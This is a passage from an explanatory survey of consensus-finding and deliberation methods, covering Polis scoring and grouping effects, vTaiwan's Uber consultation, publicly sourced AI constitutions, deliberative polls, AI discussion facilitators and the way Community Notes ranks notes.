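For the six-month weekend trial (S2), this gives 50/72 in group A and 21/32 in group B, for a product of 0.46. For permanent weekend closure (S3), it gives 64/72 and 13/32, for a product of 0.36. These products are almost the same as those from the plain rates because every resident voted. The extra numbers matter when a statement has few votes. A statement with three agreements from three votes gets 0.80 instead of 1. This is still slightly higher than the 0.79 for a statement with 80 agreements from 100 votes, so a new statement can rank highly after only a few votes.

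Polis also selects which statements people see. It gives priority to those that are new, that few people answer with "pass", that separate the groups, and that people agree with. Gelauff calculated that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepted has 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one everyone rejected, and 961 times after 30 votes. The preference for agreement saves participants from reading proposals that are unlikely to win support, but it also gives a statement little chance to recover from a bad start. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from the order in which people saw them. A software bug removed the preference for agreement between March 2025 and July 2026, so comparing conversations from that period with others might show how much the order matters.

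### When the grouping decides the winner

The Computational Democracy Project warns that group-informed consensus can vary a lot with the choice of groups. For example, suppose the software splits the town's 70-person group A into A1 and A2, so there are three groups instead of two, but everyone's votes stay the same.

| Statement | A1 (40) | A2 (30) | B (30) | Lowest group rate | Smoothed product |
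|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2: Six-month weekend trial | 40 (100%) | 9 (30%) | 20 (67%) | 30% | 0.20 |
| S3: Close every weekend | 37 (93%) | 26 (87%) | 12 (40%) | 40% | 0.31 |

S2 did better than S3 on both measures when there were two groups, but S3 does better on both once A1 and A2 are separated. The people in A2 may be impatient residents who see a trial as a delay. Their objection didn't show when the software averaged them with A1.

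Splitting a group cannot raise a statement's lowest group approval rate, because at least one of the new groups must have a rate at or below the original group's. The product of the groups' approval rates tends to fall as the number of groups grows. A statement with 70% approval in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

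The problem also occurs in real conversations. Gelauff used the final votes from 112 conversations to work out how many groups Polis would have found if it had started afresh. The result matched the published number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. The numbers sometimes differ because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff considers neither set of numbers more correct, and advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

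Polis also always looks for at least two groups. Three-quarters of the published results had exactly two, but that is weak evidence that the public was split into two camps, because the software would also have divided a population with a smooth range of views. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views. It suggests "fair clustering" methods, which are designed to represent everyone's attitudes fairly.

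Organisers can avoid some of this by using demographic groups. Remesh, for example, looks for statements with high approval across groups that the organisers define in advance. Such groups have obvious names, and nobody can create one by voting as a bloc. They are useful when a policy might harm particular people, such as disabled residents who need to park near the shops. But the organisers have to guess which differences matter, and may miss a division like the one between groups A and B. Opinion groups show divisions that nobody thought to ask about, but someone has to interpret them, and the groups depend on which statements people voted on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is "no one 'right way'" to find them.

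It seems sensible to try several groupings and check which results hold across them. In the town, neither S2 nor S3 has majority support in all three groups. The council could report that A2 and B disagree about whether weekend closures should be permanent or start as a trial, which would be more useful than naming either winner.

### Votes that nobody cast

The town is also unusual in having a complete table. In the best-known Polis conversation, on ride-hailing in Taiwan, people voted on about 27 of 196 statements on average, so roughly 86% of the table was empty. Filling the gaps with averages may make people look more alike than they are. Remesh instead predicts the missing votes. Revel and Pénigaud report that its predictions are 75% to 80% accurate, so at least one in five is wrong. The predictions are probably wrong more often for people with unusual combinations of views.

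Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, asked whether a platform could guarantee fair representation without a full table of votes. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing a list of five statements. Under a condition called justified representation, if any 200 people (a fifth of the total) all agree with some statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. Picking the five most popular statements can fail even this modest requirement. If 51% of people like one set of statements and 49% like another, the whole list may come from the first set.

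Halpern and colleagues proved that a platform that decides in advance which participants will see which statements cannot meet the condition in practice. In the worst case, and for some list lengths, the number of participants it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many participants.

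Their alternative uses earlier votes to choose what later participants see. The software keeps a provisional list of statements and shows it to new participants along with some other candidate statements. Each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. These decreasing values favour people who approve of nothing on the list yet. The software swaps in one of these candidates when doing so would raise the score enough. With this method, the number of participants needed grows only a little faster than the number of statements.

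In simulations based on 13 Polis datasets, an improved version of this method passed a demanding test of representation in 83% of cases, although each person voted on only 20 statements. Picking the most popular statements passed in 62% of cases, even when every vote was known. Halpern and colleagues had to predict the missing votes to get complete data for the test, and they left out statements with more than 60% approval because those made the task too easy. In another test, they combined votes from two Reddit forums, one of them conservative. About a quarter of voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular posts. When the representative method chose the posts with full information, fewer than a tenth of voters approved of at most one.

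The guarantee depends on controlling what people see, and it does not cover statements that arrive too late to collect enough votes. An organiser who wants the guarantee would have to set a deadline for new statements.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

In 2014, mass protesters in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement demanded a more open government. The government turned to g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, for a way to listen to large numbers of people. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the resulting process combines Polis with other software and in-person meetings. Its first big test, in the summer of 2015, was how to regulate Uber.

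The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, and paid for Facebook advertising to reach a wider mix of people. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. The question was whether Uber should have to follow the same laws as taxi companies. Moats and Tseng point out that a yes-or-no question may itself encourage people to form two camps.

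The software found four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Small and colleagues describe the final two as supporters and opponents of Uber. But the main dimension of the map accounted for only 22% of the variation in votes, and the second for another 6%. Moats and Tseng saw the two groups as ends of a single spectrum and found that many statements had supporters in both. A later vTaiwan exercise on regulating AI ended with five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

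Both sides in the Uber conversation supported liability insurance for drivers, passenger safety and fair regulation. Agreement also depended on wording. Opponents of Uber rejected a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. One of the most widely supported statements was that the government should respond to Uber by improving taxis, so that passengers could get the same quality from either. A questionnaire written in advance could easily have omitted this proposal.

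Some people objected to the exercise itself, arguing that Uber was already breaking the law and that the government should simply enforce it. A moderator deleted several long statements along these lines. A shorter version, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote, said that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other statement. This could mean that few people held the view, or that those who held it had little reason to stay and vote.

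Moats and Tseng report that the transport ministry revised several clauses of its regulations to incorporate the consensus, but the dispute continued. In December 2016 the legislature sharply raised fines for unlicensed ride-sharing, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Two months later Uber suspended its app, explaining in *We Look Forward To Serving You Again* (2017) that the rules made it impossible to operate well.

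Uber came back by working with car rental firms. The ministry regarded this as a taxi service under another name and, according to Taipei Times (2019), moved to require rental firms to charge by the hour or day. Uber then changed its model again and brought in local taxi fleets. The participants in 2015 had agreed that Uber should be insured and fairly regulated, but not on whether it was a taxi company, and much of the later conflict was about that question.

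### Public rules for a language model

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of vote to write rules for an AI system. Anthropic trains its language models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rates possible answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and training steers it towards the better ones. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

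Their 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed some because training could not achieve them, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. Polis found two opinion groups. Most statements had fairly high support in both, with a median group-informed consensus of 0.70.

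The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two would be comparable. This set the cut-off for inclusion at 0.723, about the score of a statement with 85% approval in each group. They had no independent reason for that number. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that, for example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

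About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but it reflected Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

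These tests compare the models' general behaviour but don't measure how closely each model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how well models follow specific principles. The process also didn't include a way to choose between conflicting principles. Participants could support both honesty and kindness without deciding what the AI should do when being honest would be unkind.

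*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern the model for everyone. Group-informed consensus partly addresses this objection, since a principle needs strong support in both opinion groups. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. If 15% of the people in each group rejected a principle, it could still pass, and those people would not appear as a group.

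AI companies have continued to ask the public how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI reported, in *Collective alignment*, that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and had changed some of its published rules where people disagreed with them. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. Interest has also spread to slower methods, such as citizens' assemblies. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, by noting that polls give only a broad indication of public opinion on proposals to regulate AI.

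### Collecting values instead of opinions

A vote on a rule records whether someone supports it, but not why. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the reasons directly. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In the town, a resident who opposes closing the street might care about whether older neighbours can reach the chemist without asking for help, while a supporter might care about whether children can go out alone. These concerns are not positions on the closure, and each resident might well recognise the other's.

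The method starts with a difficult question that a user might ask an AI system. A language model interviews each participant about what the system should pay attention to when answering, and turns the conversation into a short "values card". Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. If enough participants think so, an arrow leads from the first value's card to the second's for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form a "moral graph", and the values that many arrows lead to become candidates for guiding the AI.

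This asks people to compare values in a particular context, rather than counting how many people hold each one. A value that few people held at first can rank highest if others see it as an improvement on their own. In the town, residents on both sides might judge it wiser to consider everyone who cannot drive, young or old.

The researchers tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although nobody had labelled those people as experts.

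High satisfaction on such questions is encouraging, but people may be satisfied with a thoughtful interview whatever its result. The language model also has a lot of influence because its wording of the cards affects how attractive each value sounds. People who agree that it is wise to consider both a woman's circumstances and her faith may still disagree about what to advise her. The paper covers collecting and combining the values, and leaves training a model on the result to later work.

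## Holding the discussion, with and without an AI facilitator

People who vote on Polis cannot reply to one another, so their votes show what they thought before hearing the other side's reasons. In a discussion, they can hear those reasons. Whether this brings them closer to agreement depends on who takes part and how the organisers run the discussion. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Fishkin's deliberative polls.

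### America in One Room

In September 2019, voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, followed the usual steps of a deliberative poll. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report its results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

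1. A survey organisation recruits a random sample that matches the population on chosen traits. The Dallas sample had 526 registered voters.
2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any material. In Dallas they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered almost the same questions at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.
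3. The organisers hand out a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views check it first.
4. Participants join small groups at random, with about 13 people in each in this case. A trained moderator makes sure that the group covers the arguments on both sides, and gives no hint of their own opinion.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
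6. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.

Nobody asks the participants to reach a joint decision. Any consensus has to appear in their separate answers, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a position leaned the same way as their party's strongest partisans. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was significant compared with the control group on 20, counting one proposal that both parties ended up supporting. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals.

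Sometimes both parties moved in the same direction instead of meeting in the middle. On a proposal to admit fewer refugees, average support fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats. The gap narrowed because the Republicans moved further. On a proposal to give every newborn a savings bond, support fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. In both cases, a mediator who split the difference between the parties' starting figures would have chosen a point above both parties' final figures.

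The strongest partisans' movement was significant compared with the control group on all 26 proposals. This comparison matters because people who start at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so some might moderate by chance. Feelings towards the other party also became warmer. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher scores are warmer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings changed by less than one point.

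As with the Japanese poll on pensions, these surveys cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing and the experts. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately and found little or no change among people who only received information. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again about a year later and found that the two groups' voting intentions differed significantly. Some other effects had faded by then.

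A smaller event in Philadelphia in June 2025 brought together 175 Pennsylvania voters and had a control group of 502. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, reaching about 70% in both parties. Democrats' support for requiring photo ID at the polls, initially a Republican position, rose from 48% to 57%.

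The parties moved apart on other proposals. Support for admitting more low-skilled workers doubled from 25% to 50%, but it rose by 28 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans, which widened the gap. On grants for rural hospitals, Democratic support rose from 89% to 97% while Republican support fell from 83% to 72%. These figures are weaker evidence than the results from Dallas because they are not adjusted for changes in the control group and each party's figure comes from a fairly small number of people.

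### Single-peaked preferences

A discussion can also help a group decide without bringing people's first choices closer together. Suppose a committee of nine residents ranks three plans for the town's main street: keep it open, close it at weekends, or close it every day.

| Members | Ranking before the discussion | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | open, weekends, daily | unchanged |
| 3 | weekends, daily, open | unchanged |
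| 2 | daily, open, weekends | daily, weekends, open |

Before the discussion, keeping the street open beats weekend closure by six votes to three, weekend closure beats daily closure by seven to two, and daily closure beats keeping the street open by five to four. Whichever plan the committee picks, a majority would prefer another. The two members in the last row think a weekend closure would annoy drivers and achieve nothing. If the discussion persuades them that it would at least be a start, weekend closure beats keeping the street open by five to four and still beats daily closure by seven to two, so the cycle disappears even though nobody has changed their first choice.

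The committee's preferences are now single-peaked, which means that when the plans are arranged from open to closed, each member likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The two members had broken this pattern by ranking the middle option last.

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles because, when an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Against any option nearer the "open" end, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is the same or nearer the "closed" end, since the other option is further away from them in the same direction. Together they form a majority. The same reasoning works towards the other end. In the committee, the fifth of the nine members is in the middle and wants weekend closures.

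A cycle is a set of options in which every option loses to another one in the set. The argument about the middle person applies to any set of options on the line, so every such set has a winner and cannot be a cycle.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion has this effect. Using data from deliberative polls, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line. In the committee, that share rises from seven in nine to nine in nine. In the polls, the share increased after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the options themselves did not generally increase, so the rise was not just a by-product of people coming to want the same thing.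 This is evidence for what Dryzek and Niemeyer call a preference meta-consensus.

However, the organisers may have supplied the line. If the council's briefing presents every plan as a point between "open" and "closed", residents may adopt that scale and stop considering a car park, which doesn't fit on it. The committee would then avoid the cycle partly because the briefing had narrowed the question.

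### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Discussion can also push people apart. People who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after talking among themselves, which Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation.

One reason is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for the view they already hold. Suppose four residents favour closing the street. Each knows two arguments for closure that the others haven't heard, and all four know the same argument against it. Each starts with two arguments for and one against but has heard eight for and one against by the end of the meeting, so each can become more convinced without being irrational. The other reason is social comparison. People notice where the group stands and move towards it, either because they assume the others are right or because they want to be accepted.

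A group like this may report growing agreement. If the town held separate meetings for opinion groups A and B, members of each group could come to agree more with one another while the two groups' views moved further apart.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberative polls counter both mechanisms. Random assignment to groups, balanced briefings and opposing experts expose participants to a wider range of arguments, and moderators raise points from the briefing that the group has missed. To limit social pressure, groups do not take a show of hands, and participants give their final answers in private. The results from Dallas fit this explanation, but every participant had all of these features, so the experiment cannot show which were necessary.

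An AI facilitator could help or harm a discussion, depending on what its designers ask it to do. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two designs in online chats about Dutch climate policy. A "supportive" AI summarised the conversation, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. A "deliberative" AI looked for a missing viewpoint, using profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, and presented evidence for it. Fewer participants moved further in their group's initial direction with the deliberative AI than with the supportive one. The pilot had only 16 students and no discussions without AI, so it is less useful for estimating the effect than for warning that a facilitator that looks for common ground among people who already lean one way may strengthen that lean.

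### Moderating without a moderator

Bringing hundreds of people to one city is expensive, and so is training moderators for every small group. Researchers at Stanford University built an online platform that runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). The software manages the speakers and the agenda. It also encourages quiet participants to speak, and does so privately, whereas a moderator in a physical room would usually have to prompt them in front of everyone. It can also suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed.

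Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment in which Grönlund and others randomly assigned people to an in-person discussion with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or the automated platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A study in Nepal, which used only audio and had less reliable technology, mostly confirmed this. These results suggest a human moderator may not be essential for changing opinions, although similar shifts do not prove the discussions were equally good. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, acknowledge they have not managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and meals at which participants get to know one another.

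In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used the platform to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Discussion can bring out conditions like these, which a single vote for or against agents would not record.

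### An AI facilitator for dividing money between charities

A facilitator based on a language model can manage speakers and also write its own messages, asking questions or summarising what people have said. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested such facilitators at Google DeepMind in two experiments with 879 participants. These facilitators took part in live text chats, whereas the Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to endorse.

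Groups of three participants helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, each person privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice with the group for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that all three members chose the same split. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations, so everyone had a reason to agree with or without a facilitator.

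The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, using the same short instructions for each. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised the conversation, while the other followed a list of principles and stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Each group experienced all three conditions in random order.

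Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after discussion was already 100. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, though measurements from the second experiment do not support this.

| Average per five-minute chat | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
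|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Participation did not become more equal, and people did not feel more heard when asked straight after each round. In the first experiment, Gemini, the summarising facilitator, averaged 539 words per chat, compared with 116 for the three human participants combined. People may have enjoyed having their comments acknowledged and organised, which could feel inclusive even if the quietest person still said little.

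The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than groups with no facilitator did, and groups with the summarising one gave it a share 3.8 points lower. Transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators repeated the splits people proposed, including unusual ones. If one member suggests 70% for an orphans' charity and the facilitator repeats the figure while asking for comments, the others may start bargaining around 70%.

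This analysis was exploratory. It involved 18 comparisons (nine charities and two facilitators), so a difference could have appeared by chance, but the result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. It shows that a supposedly neutral facilitator can change what a group agrees on without changing the group's agreement score, which matters for the legitimacy of the outcome. It doesn't show that either facilitator was biased against women's causes, or that the groups without one made better choices.

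Each round's discussion lasted at most five minutes and involved people who mostly agreed by the end. The discussions took place in November 2025 and used small, fast models. Stronger models might facilitate better or steer the conversation more effectively. There was no human facilitator for comparison, and a human who summarised the conversation might steer it too.

### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

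Another option is to use AI before people meet and leave the discussion to them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and federal funding for public broadcasting.

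After reading a short briefing, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was instructed not to take sides or try to change anyone's mind. Others spent the time answering the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then had a ten-minute text discussion without an AI.

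To score the discussions, Li and colleagues adapted the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists created to study parliamentary debates. It is based on Habermas's ideas about good discussion and has seven parts:

- how well speakers justify their positions;
- the content of the justification, such as whether it appeals to the common good or to one group's interests;
- respect for the groups that a policy affects;
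- respect for other people's demands;
- respect for counterarguments;
- efforts to build consensus;
- engagement with the conversation, which replaced a measure of participation designed for parliaments.

A language model scored each relevant message on every part and added up the scores. The group's result was the average total for its messages. The similarly named Deliberative Reason Index instead measures whether people's preferences match their reasons.

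Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone, while reflecting alone had no detectable benefit over the video. The advantage came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the video groups. In the 88 groups without opposing views, scores were similar whatever people had done beforehand.

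Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video (d = 0.14). This resembles group polarisation, because someone rehearsing their own arguments alone hears few from the other side. The chatbot may have helped by asking about the opposing view and responding to the answers. People who had used it reported understanding opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did, but the difference was no longer significant after the group discussion.

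The language model Gemma 4 31B was both the chatbot and the judge, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second language model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and considered them reliable. The index also gives higher scores to people who explain their reasons in a well-organised way, a kind of bias that Iris Marion Young described.

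### Good discussion without agreement

Higher scores on the Discourse Quality Index need not mean more agreement. Only one of the index's seven parts is about building consensus. Suppose one resident writes "I'm against closing the street". Another explains that the closure would stop morning deliveries, accepts that it would make the street safer for children, and still opposes it. The second message would score much higher, even though both residents oppose the closure. Better discussion may even reveal disagreement, for example if two supporters of "regular closures" discover that one means Sundays and the other every day.

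In the chatbot experiment, opinions changed by almost the same total amount in all three conditions: 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. The chatbot mainly affected when opinions changed. During the reflection stage, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 17% of video watchers, who changed more during the discussion.

The distance between the most extreme members of each group shrank most among chatbot users during the discussion, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 for writing and 0.37 for the video. Each change was statistically significant, but this does not show that the changes differed from one another. The chatbot may help people converge, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it improves what they say.

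People can also agree without discussing an issue well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, groups without opposing views had lower-quality discussions. In the charity experiment, where most groups ended in nearly perfect agreement, the principles-based facilitator detected missing justifications or premature consensus 636 times in 225 chats, or almost three times per five-minute chat.

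## Ranking existing statements by support across groups

A consultation or discussion can produce hundreds of statements. Before anyone drafts a new text, it makes sense to check whether both sides already accept one of them. The scores in the town example can identify such statements once software has sorted people into groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), places people on a line instead of in groups, and uses that line to separate broad from one-sided support.

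### How Community Notes works

Contributors on X can write a short note that corrects a misleading post or adds context, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, the note appears publicly under the post only "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Most notes are about facts, but ranking them poses the same problem as ranking statements about values.

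The software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with a formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Leniency is how readily a person generally rates notes as helpful. A leaning is a position on a line with zero in the middle. The software is not given anyone's political views. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate the same notes alike close together. The last term of the formula accounts for support that comes only from people who lean the same way, and the note's helpfulness is the support left over. In the core model, X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

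Suppose the overall mean is 0.17, every rater has a leniency of 0, and each rater has a lean of either +0.7 or −0.7. There are two notes, one slanted and one plain.

| | Slanted note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Leaning | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from a +0.7 rater | 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.56 = 0.83 | 0.17 + 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.69 |
| Predicted rating from a −0.7 rater | 0.17 + 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.29 | 0.17 + 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.55 |
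| Average if nine raters in ten lean +0.7 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness of at least 0.40? | No | Yes |

(A prediction below zero means that the person will almost certainly choose "not helpful".) The slanted note has the higher average because most raters share its slant, but only the plain note passes.

When the two camps are equally far from zero, as here, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' ratings minus the overall mean, so each camp counts equally regardless of size. For the slanted note, the camps' ratings of 0.83 and −0.29 average 0.27, and subtracting the overall mean of 0.17 gives a helpfulness of 0.10.

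The same calculation works for the town. If group A were at +0.7 and group B at −0.7, the average of the two groups' approval rates would be 0.68 for the six-month weekend trial (S2), 0.65 for both permanent weekend closure (S3) and the car park (S4), and 0.53 for daily closure (S1). S2 ranks first again, but by much less than under the lowest-rate test, because an average, like the product of rates, lets high approval in one group offset low approval in the other. The limit on leaning restricts this offsetting. S1 would have a leaning of 0.61, which is over the limit, so it would fail however strongly group A supported it.

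Other companies have copied the idea. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, Facebook, Instagram and Threads publish a note when people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. A contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count. Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries.

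### Notes that never get enough ratings

Notes seem to work when they appear. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and another in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

Most notes never appear, however. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful", while 88.1% still needed more ratings, even though about 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Notes that did appear took an average of 26 hours, and by then most of the post's eventual viewers had already seen it.

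Some of the missing notes are poor, and others divide the raters, so the system is right to hold them back. But many lack only ratings. To stop a few early ratings from deciding the result, the software pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Take a note with k real ratings, and let r be their average after subtracting the effects of the mean, leniency and leaning. Then

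helpfulness = r × k / (k + 9)

A note needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40 if r is 0.45, as for the plain note, but only 18 if r is 0.60.

Under this formula, a "somewhat helpful" rating from a rater with no leaning and average leniency is worth 0.5 − 0.17, or 0.33. That is below the threshold of 0.40, so the rating makes a note near the threshold less likely to pass, although the rater probably meant it as mild support.

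Laprevotte refitted the core model and found 529,847 notes that had passed its other tests but fell short on helpfulness. Of these, 33.7% would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Waiting rarely helped, and 44% of such notes that were at least six months old had received no ratings after their first day from contributors whose ratings count.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already published. The new note would appear if the evidence for it was at least as strong as the evidence for five of those notes on each of eight measures, such as the support and opposition from each side. It would also have to pass a few safety checks. Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. For notes published under both the new rule and X's existing system,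 the new rule was typically 0.9 hours faster.

To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings that X had collected by showing notes to people at random. About 86% of these ratings were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 91% for the notes X chose itself, so the extra coverage would reduce quality slightly. The rule would also make it easier for a few cooperating accounts to promote a note, but harder for them to suppress one. A replay cannot show how people would have rated the added notes once they were public.

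According to a 2025 public comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X also responded to criticism of the delays by piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025. Laprevotte describes a second scorer, introduced around then, that requires fewer ratings to publish a note. The need for scoring that uses fewer ratings is growing, because X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, while people still have to rate them.

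The shortage of raters affects small language communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all the notes they studied. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate. The rule seems to treat most languages alike, but it needs raters from both sides, and a small community may not have enough of them.

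### One line or two

A single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Suppose two contributors have the same politics, but one trusts public health agencies and the other doesn't. If both find a note about vaccine safety helpful, it has support across a real divide. But the model may put them at the same point on the line and treat them as like-minded.

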